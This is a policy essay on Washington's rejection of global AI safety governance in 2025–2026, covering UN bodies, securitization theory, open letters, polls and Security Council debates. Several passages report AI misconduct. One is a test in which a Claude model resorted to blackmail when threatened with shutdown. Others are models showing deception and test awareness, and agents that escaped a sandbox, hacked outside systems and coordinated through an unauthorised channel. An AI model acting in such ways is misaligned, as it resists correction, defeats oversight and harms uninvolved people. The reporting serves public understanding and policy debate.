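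American officials were also missing from the speakers at AI Safety Connect, an event held alongside the Assembly that week to discuss what global red lines for AI should look like. The speakers included policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India, and people from the safety institutes of Canada, China and Singapore. Nicolas Miailhe, one of the organisers, told Axios that he wished the American government were "more publicly supportive".

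CSIS describes the speech as opposition to "any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives", and believes this included voluntary agreements. Kratsios's wording was narrower, since he spoke of cooperation among statesmen and partnerships with allies. The United States' absence from the Dialogue the next day makes the broad reading more credible, because the Dialogue is voluntary and non-binding and excludes military AI, so the United States would have given up no control by attending.

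CSIS also shows that this position was new, even for Trump. In his first term, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, welcomed similar principles from the G20, and in 2020 helped found the Global Partnership on AI, an international research and policy group. The United States declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, but its officials did not explicitly reject global governance of AI until September.

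### The disarmament committee

The Panel and the Dialogue do not cover military AI, which the UN handles mainly in the First Committee, where the General Assembly deals with disarmament. South Korea and the Netherlands had introduced the first Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024, and Guterres had since urged states to begin a dedicated process open to all of them.

In the prepared text of the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, American diplomats called attempts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive". They repeated Kratsios's rejection of centralized control and global governance almost word for word, and described it as "the President's clearly stated policy". They also wrote that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty".

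The United States said it expected military AI to reduce unintentional harm by giving commanders a clearer view of the battlefield, and to increase confidence in arms control agreements. Better information can spare civilians, but a faster system can also leave a commander less time to notice an error. Pakistan's defence minister had made that point in the Security Council four months after his country's armed conflict with India, when he said that AI "compresses decision time" and narrows the window for diplomacy.

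In the October text, the diplomats rejected UN control without mentioning existential risk, so they did not rely on Kratsios's claim that the fear of catastrophe is an ideological fixation. The administration was still willing to use the UN against some dangers that cross borders, including cyberattacks, which AI was already making easier. In the same statement, the diplomats complained of ransomware and of state-sponsored attacks on energy, communications and health care. Because these threats "are shared globally", they wrote, it was important for UN members to keep promoting a secure cyberspace through the First Committee. They also asked all countries to strengthen "the global nonproliferation regime" and to hold violators to account.

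## Why did Washington reject the framing, and do its reasons hold?

The administration usually argued against the global AI safety framing without making any claim about how dangerous AI is, as when American diplomats rejected UN control of AI in October 2025. Its officials and supporters gave five reasons for abandoning the framing: restraint would hand the lead to China, safety rules protect large companies, "safety" had become a cover for censorship, international bodies threaten sovereignty, and existential risk is speculation. Only the last reason concerns whether the danger is real. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone could accept the other four, but would then have to look for a response that did not rely on Chinese goodwill or a UN agency.

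### If America paused

Vance gave the best-known version of the China argument in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. He had read "AI 2027", a scenario in which a fictional company's most advanced model starts deceiving its creators in late 2027 and secretly plans to shape its successor. A committee from government and industry must then decide whether to stop. In one ending the committee races on and the machines eventually replace people, while in the other it slows down enough for humans to keep control.

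*Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (Pethokoukis, 2025) quotes Vance's exchange with Douthat. Vance said he was "worried about this stuff" and gave the example of a world without cybersecurity, in which no bank account is safe. Douthat asked whether the government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

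So Vance doubted that America could safely stop alone, but he didn't call the scenario absurd or rule out a pause. How much follows from that doubt depends on what the winner of the race would get, and his answer is consistent with two possibilities. If the winner gains lasting dominance, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. But nobody gains by racing if the winner loses control of its own AI, and each government would then gladly stop once it was sure that the other had.

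People outside Trump's circle also fear Chinese dominance. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, said in a Carnegie Endowment interview that if China dominated AI worldwide, it would spread models with the Communist Party's values built in.

The best reply is that a pause could be mutual and verifiable. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, so inspectors would have something physical to look for, as they do with nuclear weapons. They would also have some time to detect a violation. In 2026 CAISI estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies secretly continued at their old pace, the Chinese companies would need about eight months to catch up. If inspectors discovered this after three months, the United States would still be about five months ahead.

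That calculation is optimistic because more efficient training methods could shrink the data centres that inspectors look for, and China could steal an American model instead of training its own. Yoshua Bengio, who made the case for verification at the Security Council, asked for more research on it because the technology was not ready. The reply is therefore a good reason for a government to develop verification and offer talks, but Vance could not have concluded from it in 2025 that China would keep its word. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, still saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

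Racing has similar problems, though. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Foreign spies threaten the American lead whether or not Washington negotiates, and the country that is behind may attack if it sees its rival's AI as a threat to its existence. On this account, racing carries a serious risk of war with China except under special conditions, for example if Chinese leaders thought they were likely enough to win the race that an attack was not worth the risk.

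Some analysts doubt that there is a single race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said on Douthat's podcast Interesting Times, in the episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), that the two countries have very different goals for AI. Pethokoukis recalls that American analysts in the early Cold War assumed the Soviet Union was far ahead in building long-range bombers and missiles, when it had built few. He opposes a pre-emptive pause but thinks Washington should ask Beijing early what it believes about superintelligence.

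The China argument is strong against a unilateral halt but much weaker against the policies Trump cancelled, such as Biden's reporting requirement, which hardly slowed companies down. Beating China also would not end the race between American companies, which Ferguson treats as separate and considers barely controlled.

### Who gains from safety rules?

Vance's complaint about incumbents rests on sound economics. Suppose that testing a model and documenting the results costs every developer $5 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue will barely notice, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank will spend half its money in the first year. The large company may then benefit from the rule overall, because the rule takes a bigger share of its smaller competitors' money. Hodges (2025), head of technology policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation, stresses in *Vance Outlines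 an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* that Vance promised "Big Tech" and "little tech" a level playing field. He also recalls that Vance had once called the large companies "fundamentally parasitic".

The largest AI companies mostly campaigned against safety rules, which suggests the rules were not mainly a tool of the incumbents. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Many start-ups and investors opposed it too. Anthropic gave an amended version lukewarm support.

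The pattern continued when the White House asked for ideas for the AI Action Plan. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the major developers presented AI as a contest between nations. Google, for example, described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". The paper argues that officials who equate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, an article in the foreign policy newsletter Nonzero, notes that Sam Altman used to advocate international regulation, and suggests that he stopped once he saw that fear of China kept regulators away. That explanation is a guess about his motives, but by 2025 the incumbents Vance distrusted had more to gain from Vance's argument about China than from safety rules.

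Anthropic is the main exception, since it wanted the government to require public reports on safety tests. Its position is some evidence for Vance's suspicion, but many people who don't sell AI models wanted similar rules. Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*, shares the worry about industry capture and says he left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously. He points out that large companies are not the only ones giving warnings, and that company leaders kept talking about catastrophic risks under Trump even though they had little incentive to do so.

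The danger of capture is also a reason to write rules carefully. The computing threshold in Biden's order, for example, burdened only the largest companies in 2023. Such a threshold has to rise as computing gets cheaper, or it will eventually cover small companies too.

### Safety and speech

In Paris, Vance promised that the government would "never restrict our citizens' right to free speech" (Fortune, 2025). According to Hodges, Vance also argued that too much risk aversion fuels ideological censorship, and his main example was the EU's Digital Services Act, which he accused of censoring people under the guise of fighting misinformation.

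The charge had some basis in America too. Harris's definition of AI safety included disinformation, and NIST's voluntary guide to AI risk mentioned misinformation until Trump's advisers told the agency to remove it. A government that is allowed to decide which answers are "safe" can also label answers it dislikes unsafe, and its successor will inherit that power.

But the Digital Services Act is about what online platforms do with the content people post. It does not involve testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, or whether an AI agent will copy itself onto another computer. AISI's published tests of American models covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, not political opinions.

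*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* compares official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China, published between 2023 and 2025, to find which words occur near "safety" more often than chance would predict. In the American texts, the strongest associations were with "robustness" and "reliability", followed by "risk mitigation", "auditor" and "freedom". In the Chinese texts, the strongest was with "stability", and generated content and its labelling were central to the whole network of terms. By this measure, the charge of censorship fits Chinese policy better than American policy. The method is crude, however, because it measures only how close words are to each other in a few official documents, and an agency that writes about robustness may also police opinions.

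Controlling speech and preventing technical danger sometimes overlap. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is withholding information, and someone has to decide which questions it should refuse. The Trump administration also still cared what models say. CAISI counts how often Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's claims, and one of Trump's orders keeps "woke AI" out of federal procurement. The fear of censorship can justify removing references to misinformation from a safety guide, and perhaps dropping a word associated with it. But it gives no reason to stop testing models for weapons-related risks, and the administration kept those tests.

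### What sovereignty protects

Kratsios made the case for sovereignty at the Security Council in September 2025. The powers UN bodies have today are less worrying than what they could become. International institutions often begin as forums for discussion, and the principles they agree on can turn into standards that companies must meet to sell abroad. American voters cannot remove the officials who run these institutions. Some scholars of existential risk have a related concern. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears's proposal for "existential security", Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. An institution that could stop a dangerous AI project anywhere would need enormous power over every country.

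The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue can only report and discuss. They do not fit Trump's description of global governance, reported by Nonzero, as a form of "coercion and dominance". If Kratsios feared what the bodies might become, American officials had a reason to attend and steer them.

Nonzero's more basic objection is that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic started abroad with the help of AI, or from a self-replicating cyberweapon. The United States is free to make its own laws but may be unable to enforce them in a foreign laboratory. A treaty also restricts only the governments that choose to join it, so signing one exercises sovereignty as much as it limits it.

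Few people in Washington pressed these points. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports international regulation, told Nonzero's podcast that five or ten years earlier everyone he talked to in the AI safety community had wanted international cooperation. Then, he said, people "went to Washington and started playing insider politics". This is only his recollection, and he concedes that some of his colleagues sincerely want America to beat China.

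### Is existential risk speculation?

Kratsios ridiculed existential risk without arguing against it. Yann LeCun, a better-known and more careful sceptic, told the Security Council in December 2024 that there was no evidence that current forms of AI present such a risk.

The sceptics' case is clearest when the argument they reject is set out in steps. According to Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, the basic argument about AI that seeks power has four:

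1. Some AI systems will soon be capable enough to pose an existential risk.
2. Some of these systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals.
3. Some of those will seek power in order to achieve their goals.
4. They will succeed so far that humanity permanently loses its power over its own future.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. If each step had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the probability of the catastrophe would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. A sceptic can add that nobody knows the actual probabilities, and that much of the evidence came from staged tests. In a fictional scenario in May 2025, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when testers told it that it faced shutdown.

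But uncertainty about the numbers does not favour the sceptics. A 6 percent chance of losing humanity's future would be an emergency, and someone who calls the estimate worthless has no better grounds for putting the chance at zero. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Hadshar's own conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it does not exist. LeCun's sentence was also about current systems, while the people who signed the extinction statement were mostly worried about future ones.

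The evidence has since grown. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the second edition of the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, and more than a hundred other experts helped review the research for it. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full control over the content. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that in the year since the first edition some frontier models had shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (recognising when they are being tested). Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical" until then. The experts also found that AI's better scientific abilities had increased the threat of new biological weapons. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology news site heise, adds that AI systems had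 become better at working autonomously and that the risk of losing control of them remained.

These findings bear mainly on the second and third steps of Hadshar's list. Deceiving testers does not amount to a takeover, and the report does not show that extinction is likely. It also makes no policy recommendations, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes, so a government could accept every finding and still refuse to join an international body. But "speculation" no longer describes loss of control well, especially after agents in a British test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 2026.

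### An ordinary matter or a national one?

The five reasons don't establish whether the administration desecuritized AI or still treated it as a security matter and changed only the referent object (what is to be protected) from humanity to the nation. Desecuritizing AI would mean moving it out of emergency politics and into ordinary politics, where officials weigh benefits and drawbacks as they do with cars or medicines.

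*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes security talk about threats, which names an enemy and justifies exceptional measures, from security talk about risks, which calls for precautions against harm that may not come from any one actor. To apply this distinction, the researchers labelled passages in 25 American texts. In Biden's order, "regulation" made up about 20 percent of the labels and "militarization" less than 2 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, regulation made up 3 percent and militarization 11 percent, and the report mentioned China 696 times.

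The article suggests that documents from Trump's first term tended to focus on threats and those from Biden's term on risks, but it calls the comparison inconclusive. The commission's job was to think about national security, so its report may reflect that more than the president's views.

Nobody appears to have applied the same labels to the 2025 speeches and plans, but the administration's main decisions can be sorted by hand.

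| Decision or statement | Reading it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the duty to report on frontier models | Desecuritization | Biden had used a national defence statute to impose it |
| Letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China | Desecuritization | Officials allowed trade with the main rival |
| Vance's warnings about hostile regimes | Nation as referent object | He named enemies and promised to stop them |
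| Proposed penalties for allies that supply adversaries | Nation as referent object | Washington would override normal trade relations |
| CAISI's weapons tests and the NSA's classified process | Nation as referent object | Security agencies measure the danger, partly in secret |
| Kratsios's phrase "so-called existential risk" | Either | He dismissed a threat to humanity but not threats to America |

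The evidence favours a change of referent object, meaning the thing to be protected. The administration relaxed its treatment of American developers but still treated AI as a matter of survival in its dealings with rivals. Vance told the radio host Glenn Beck that America had to stay ahead of China, and Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'* reports that he considered AI dominance critical for military defence. This emphasis on dominance suggests that the administration did not see AI as an ordinary technology.

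Classification may strengthen this national framing. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that security agencies can limit who takes part in AI programmes and control what the public hears about them, which makes it easier to present AI as a threat. It also cites export controls on chips, limits on Chinese investment and visa restrictions on Chinese researchers as signs that Washington had already succeeded in securitizing AI.

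Washington did not simply replace humanity with the nation, however, because Biden had also treated the nation as a referent object, meaning something to be protected. He introduced the chip controls in 2022, and his order on AI promised to protect "the American people". In 2025, Washington kept the nation as a referent object and dropped humanity. This still mattered for diplomacy, since Biden's officials had appealed to humanity when they asked other governments to cooperate.

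The administration could have addressed loss of control within its national frame. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats it as a national security problem alongside terrorism and strategic competition. The paper proposes that states deter one another from seeking total dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any such attempt. Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement two years earlier, was still warning of the danger, but in Washington's own terms. The administration's silence about loss of control in 2025 therefore needs another explanation, such as distrust of the people who warned about it.

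### Why appeals to humanity are hard to sustain

Securitization theorists expected something like this long before Trump's second term. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, use "macrosecuritisation" for security claims made above the level of single states, including those made for all humanity. They explain that states easily present one another as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect humanity has trouble finding an audience. Rivalry with another nation strengthens a nation's sense of who "we" are, but humanity has no outsider to unite against unless people come to see AI itself as one.

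Sears, who died in March 2023, built on this idea a theory of why appeals in humanity's name fail. Since no world government can act for humanity, he argued, the great powers decide together whether such an appeal succeeds. They usually fail when they fear one another more than the common danger. He argued that the outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups can influence the government, and what leaders believe about the threat. He studied three cases in detail: the control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the treaty against biological weapons, and AI.

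Vance's answer to Douthat fits the theory well. He took the danger from AI seriously but gave priority to the danger from China. But rivalry alone cannot explain the timing, because the United States and China were already rivals in November 2023, when both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In January 2025, the American leadership changed, and so did the groups it listened to, so Sears's second and third conditions explain more than the first.

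Other scholars propose different causes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find existing explanations for the failures over nuclear weapons and climate change unconvincing. They emphasise time, since anyone who warns of extinction is asking people to imagine that humanity's future could end. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines the atomic bomb. When it was invented, political leaders disagreed about whether it threatened everyone. By the time most people agreed, governments had built their defences around it and could no longer easily give it up. If AI follows the same course, armed forces and economies will depend on it before governments agree on how dangerous it is.

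The framing may also have been weaker in 2023 than it looked. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* argues that Washington, Brussels and Beijing used the same words for different things. American officials saw AI as a system to improve, European officials as a product to certify, and Chinese officials as part of society's infrastructure. If that is right, the governments at Bletchley Park agreed more on the wording than on the problem, and Washington gave up less in 2025 than the 2023 speeches suggest.

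A national frame can also make other countries safer. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* points out that a country which screens DNA orders to protect itself also protects its neighbours. If it guards its best models from Chinese spies, it keeps them from terrorists as well. The harm comes when officials care more about beating a rival than about the danger both face, because each side then has a reason to take fewer precautions. The Trump administration put both DNA screening and a declared race for dominance in the same plan.

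According to the theory, a leader securitizes an issue only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. The evidence is weakest here, because none of these studies measures whether Congress or the public accepted the administration's version. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, describes American policymakers as trying to stay ahead of China, keep innovation alive and calm an anxious public, and argues that these aims conflict. The public's anxiety suggests that it had not simply adopted the White House's view.

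Leaders' beliefs can also change. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that Vance told a Christian podcaster in September 2026 that some AI practices trouble him. He was uneasy about people treating machines as persons. That is far from a fear of extinction, but he had not sounded uneasy in Paris.

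## How were appeals in humanity's name received in Washington?

In autumn 2025, two coalitions of prominent people appealed in humanity's name for limits on the most dangerous AI. The Trump administration seems to have ignored both appeals. A year later, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic made more modest requests at the UN Security Council. By then, Trump had already responded to such warnings by calling the danger a hoax.

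### Red lines and a prohibition

Campaigners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". These red lines would ban uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The signatories warned of dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and human rights violations, and said people would find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI.

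More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed, but their employers did not. Z.ai, the Chinese company whose GLM-5.2 model CAISI later assessed, signed as an organisation. Most of the politicians who signed were foreign and retired. A Republican official reading the list would have found former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, a left-wing former Greek finance minister, and Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat behind California's SB 1047.

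The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence a month later, on 22 October. In a single sentence, the signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). They defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

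Like the extinction statement of 2023, this sentence doesn't say who should act, and it mentions no government, treaty or agency. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He had a point, since regulators also keep a new drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, but they have the authority to decide when the evidence is good enough. The signatories didn't say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support was enough.

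The Institute had found allies whom the red lines campaign lacked. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) led with two of them, Steve Bannon, Trump's former aide, and the radio host Glenn Beck. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Susan Rice, who had been Obama's national security adviser, also signed, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted the signatures of Prince Harry and the rapper will.i.am. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatures and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, broader than the signatories of the Center's own 2023 statement.

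### Silence from officials

Neither the White House nor congressional leaders are known to have replied to either appeal. An official may have commented without attracting much notice, but the administration evidently saw no need for a prominent answer.

Kratsios came closest to responding when he rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council, two days after the red lines campaign began. Bengio had mentioned the campaign at the same meeting, but Kratsios did not refer to it. American officials did not appear on stage at that week's AI Safety Connect event. Uma Kalkar, who works for one of its organisers, told Axios that Americans did come to such events, though "not necessarily always government". She didn't think Washington was ignoring the subject.

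Governments leave most open letters unanswered, so the administration's silence is weak evidence of hostility. It does show that famous signatories were not enough to make the administration defend its position.

The signatories included the conservatives Bannon, Beck and Moore, although Kratsios had in September grouped existential risk with social equity and "climate catastrophism", as if only progressives worried about it. Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and also unnecessary, since people could have AI that cures diseases without them. Beck had interviewed Vance about AI and the race with China. But none of the three men held office, and there is no sign that their signatures changed any federal policy.

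Republican officials could work with the Institute more easily on other subjects. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida directed state agencies to cooperate with the Institute on a course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. That project protects families in one state, and a governor can support it without taking a view on extinction.

### What Americans told pollsters

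The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its statement. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and found that 64 percent did not want superhuman AI until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, or did not want it at all (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025).

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks this figure down into 30 percent who thought that superhuman AI should never be developed and 34 percent who thought it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controlled. A majority also called the risks of extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to develop it.

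In the same poll, 73 percent supported strong regulation and 5 percent supported the current, unregulated pace of development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people who didn't support the current pace may want light rules or have no opinion, and neither amounts to opposing a race.

A random sample of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so question wording is a bigger concern than sample size. The Institute had an interest in the result because it was organising the appeal that the poll supported. It also gives money to Transformer's publisher, as the newsletter disclosed.

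The Future of Life Institute's longer analysis (2025) reports that very few respondents thought superhuman AI would never be developed, and that half expected "expert-level" AI to arrive with minimal safeguards. Many Americans apparently wanted strict rules but doubted they would get them, which may help explain why politicians felt little pressure.

A poll by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had similar results. It surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, and majorities of both parties favoured an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Steven Kull, the programme's director, said that the public is wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". Of the questions in the two polls, the treaty question comes closest to testing the administration's position, because it concerns a binding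 international rule. It did not cover a treaty on superintelligence, and people who support a ban on autonomous weapons may not support a limit on research.

Both polls predate the incidents of 2026, and they measure what people say they prefer, which differs from what they vote on. Still, the White House could not claim to have rejected these appeals because the public wanted it to.

### Agents break out

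OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the models acted autonomously. The UN's Scientific Panel studied the case in one of its first publications. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Panel described a swarm of agents that had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

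Other developers had similar trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Google disclosed incidents too. In September, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

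These agents had crossed limits set by their operators and damaged or entered systems belonging to people who had nothing to do with the tests, though they had not permanently escaped human control. Some of these cases had real victims even though the experiments were staged. A year earlier, a sceptic could have said that such behaviour happened only in staged experiments.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published their own appeal, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to help start and support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The red lines campaign had addressed all governments, whereas the employees asked Washington to take on a role that Biden's officials had claimed for it.

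In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to open their laboratories fully to independent evaluators. Roytburg reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, while Jensen Huang called the fears overblown. Huang heads Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and a slower race would require fewer of them.

The companies' conduct left them open to criticism. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about a week of these calls, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Releasing a finished model is compatible with slowing development of the next one, but a company that wanted credit for restraint without slowing down would also release it.

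### From "so-called" to "hoax"

Trump answered Amodei on Truth Social. He called the existential threat a "hoax" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a "high IQ". He also said his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and singled out Amodei by name.

This went further than anything his officials had said in 2025, when Kratsios had belittled existential risk as "so-called" without denying it.

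His threat was credible because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a rare step against an American company, and Roytburg writes that the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. Such a delay means the administration did not oppose all control of AI. ABC News reported that Trump planned to form an "AI Force" while still calling fears of AI a hoax.

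On 22 September he repeated the denial before the General Assembly and combined it with two other decisions that his officials had usually kept apart. He refused international institutions, rejecting any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to the White House text of the speech quoted in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026). He also replaced the term "artificial intelligence", announcing that the technology would now officially be called "super intelligence". The leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence", according to the Associated Press report *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026).

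Trump based the denial on who was giving the warnings, saying that those who had predicted everyone would be dead in 12 years from global warming were "now saying that AI is going to kill us all". Borenstein traces the 12 years to a 2018 UN report, which estimated when warming would pass 1.5 degrees Celsius and did not predict that everyone would die. Even an accurate comparison would prove little, because being wrong about the climate does not make someone wrong about AI. The most prominent warnings that month also came from the heads of AI companies, who are not generally known as climate campaigners.

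He conceded that "every major new technology brings challenges" and promised to be very careful, but said he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, quotes his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" and calls the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that AI must accelerate without government ground rules.

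The word "globalist" suggests a plan for world government. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking less than an hour before Trump, had asked for more oversight, the "responsible pacing" of AI and a ban on "killer robots". He also said that humanity must govern AI "before it governs us". An American ambassador had said almost the same thing in the same hall in March 2024, when she introduced the UN's first resolution on AI.

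Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, thought both men had made the subject useless. One "turns it into a science-fiction movie", he told Borenstein, and the other "turns it into a nonissue". He wanted them to debate which mechanisms would keep powerful autonomous systems under control. The Security Council took up that question the next day.

### What the companies asked of the Security Council

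On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Amodei told the members that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI."

Their language was as grave as that of the 2023 statement, which both had signed, but their requests were much more specific. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, lists Amodei's three proposals:

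- narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify that others are keeping their commitments
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents

Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new threats. He argued that rivals had cooperated before when a powerful new technology appeared. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Bengio, now co-chair of the Scientific Panel, asked for a shared definition of an AI incident,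 since governments cannot compare reports if each counts different things.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned the Council against fear and science-fiction imagery, even though his company was the one the agents had hacked. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do. He thought the biggest danger was the gap between the few who control powerful AI and everyone else, which is a reason for common rules even for people who don't accept that humanity might die out.

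None of the speakers proposed a world authority for AI, but Kratsios rejected their requests. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports him saying that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with new structures of global governance. He warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He invited allies and partners to share in the benefits of American technology, which he called "superintelligence, formerly known as AI".

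Kratsios was milder than Trump, who had called the whole threat a hoax. He acknowledged that people worry about loss of control but argued that it does not justify a pause. The word "drift" also implies that some dialogue is acceptable, and days later Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for serious AI incidents.

Kratsios's concern about how international bodies grow is legitimate, but he did not say where acceptable cooperation ends. "Drift" can be raised against any first step, however small, so Altman and Amodei could not have met his objection by asking for less.

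### Amodei's plan and the bills in Congress

In November Amodei turned to national law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation for frontier developers, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government authority to block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

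David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In Paris, Vance had raised the same suspicion about incumbents. Amodei's plan is more open to that charge than most, since he runs one of the few companies that could easily afford to comply.

The plan would also fall hardest on Anthropic and its closest rivals. A start-up that trains no frontier models would face none of these duties, and a compulsory wait hurts the leader more than a follower. Anthropic could still gain if the rules discouraged newcomers from reaching the frontier. But to prove capture, Sacks would have to show that the rules serve Anthropic better than they serve the public, and using the phrase doesn't prove that. His objection is at least independent of Trump's, because someone who thinks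 the danger is a hoax can reject the rules without asking who profits from them.

Members of Congress were less dismissive. By 4 December they had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

These bills differ in strictness. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm to outsiders from their models' unintended actions, and let the government demand limits on how fast capabilities grow.

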